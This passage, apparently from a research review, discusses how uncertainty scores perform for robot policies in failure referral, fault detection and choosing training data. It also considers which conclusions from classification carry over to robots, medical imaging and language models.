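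This test favoured referral because the supervisor had trained on the same kinds of alteration. With the wrist camera blacked out, the supervisor completed 50% of the runs and the original policy completed none. When something partly hid the target object, the supervisor did 9 percentage points worse than the original policy, so referring those cases would have caused more failures. The test also left out action entropy, the simplest score, so it doesn't show how much that score would have achieved.

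Unfamiliar inputs didn't always cause failures. Mild noise in the images raised the score of a head that read only the wrist camera, but the policy succeeded as often as before. The heads could also miss a fault. When the robot reported its arm 3 cm from its true position, the context head detected the error no better than chance. That head combines eight numbers for the robot's state with 2,880 features from the images and the instruction. A head that read only the state numbers detected the error every time, which suggests that a developer should also monitor each input separately.

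The scores were more clearly useful for choosing new training data. After 75 requests for demonstrations, policies trained with requests guided by the context head completed 65.7% of runs, compared with 61.9% for velocity-field disagreement and 54.7% for random requests. Part of the gain over random requests may come from avoiding duplicates. All 75 requests guided by the context head returned new demonstrations, while random requests returned only about 46 because many were for demonstrations already in the training data.

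### Which conclusions carry over

The maximum softmax probability works as a baseline because exactly one class is correct, so one minus the probability of the chosen class estimates the chance of an error. This fails when several outputs are acceptable. A robot can reach a cup from the left or the right, and a policy that has learned both routes has high action entropy even if both always succeed. In the robot study, action entropy was clearly worse than velocity-field disagreement and the two heads at ranking cases across tasks. Language models can word a correct answer in several ways, which causes the same problem, although grouping answers by meaning partly solves it. The finding that the baseline is hard to beat therefore shouldn't be extended to robot policies.

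Chow's rule carries over to these tasks because it applies to any loss. On the glioma scans, as on photographs, leaving out the aleatoric part of the uncertainty never improved error detection. A blood-pressure monitor should reject the estimates with the largest expected error, and a robot should ask for help where it is most likely to fail, if the helper is equally good everywhere. If the helper's skill varies, as the supervisor's did, the robot should refer the cases where the helper adds most, and there is a stronger case for using an epistemic score to choose them.

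The robot benchmark shares a problem with out-of-distribution detection, where a score can do well on a test by recognising unfamiliar inputs even though the stated goal is to predict failures. Counting demonstrations revealed this with almost no effort. In any of these tasks, a developer can try a similarly crude baseline, such as tumour size for segmentation or answer length for a language model, before adopting an estimator that may only be measuring the same thing.
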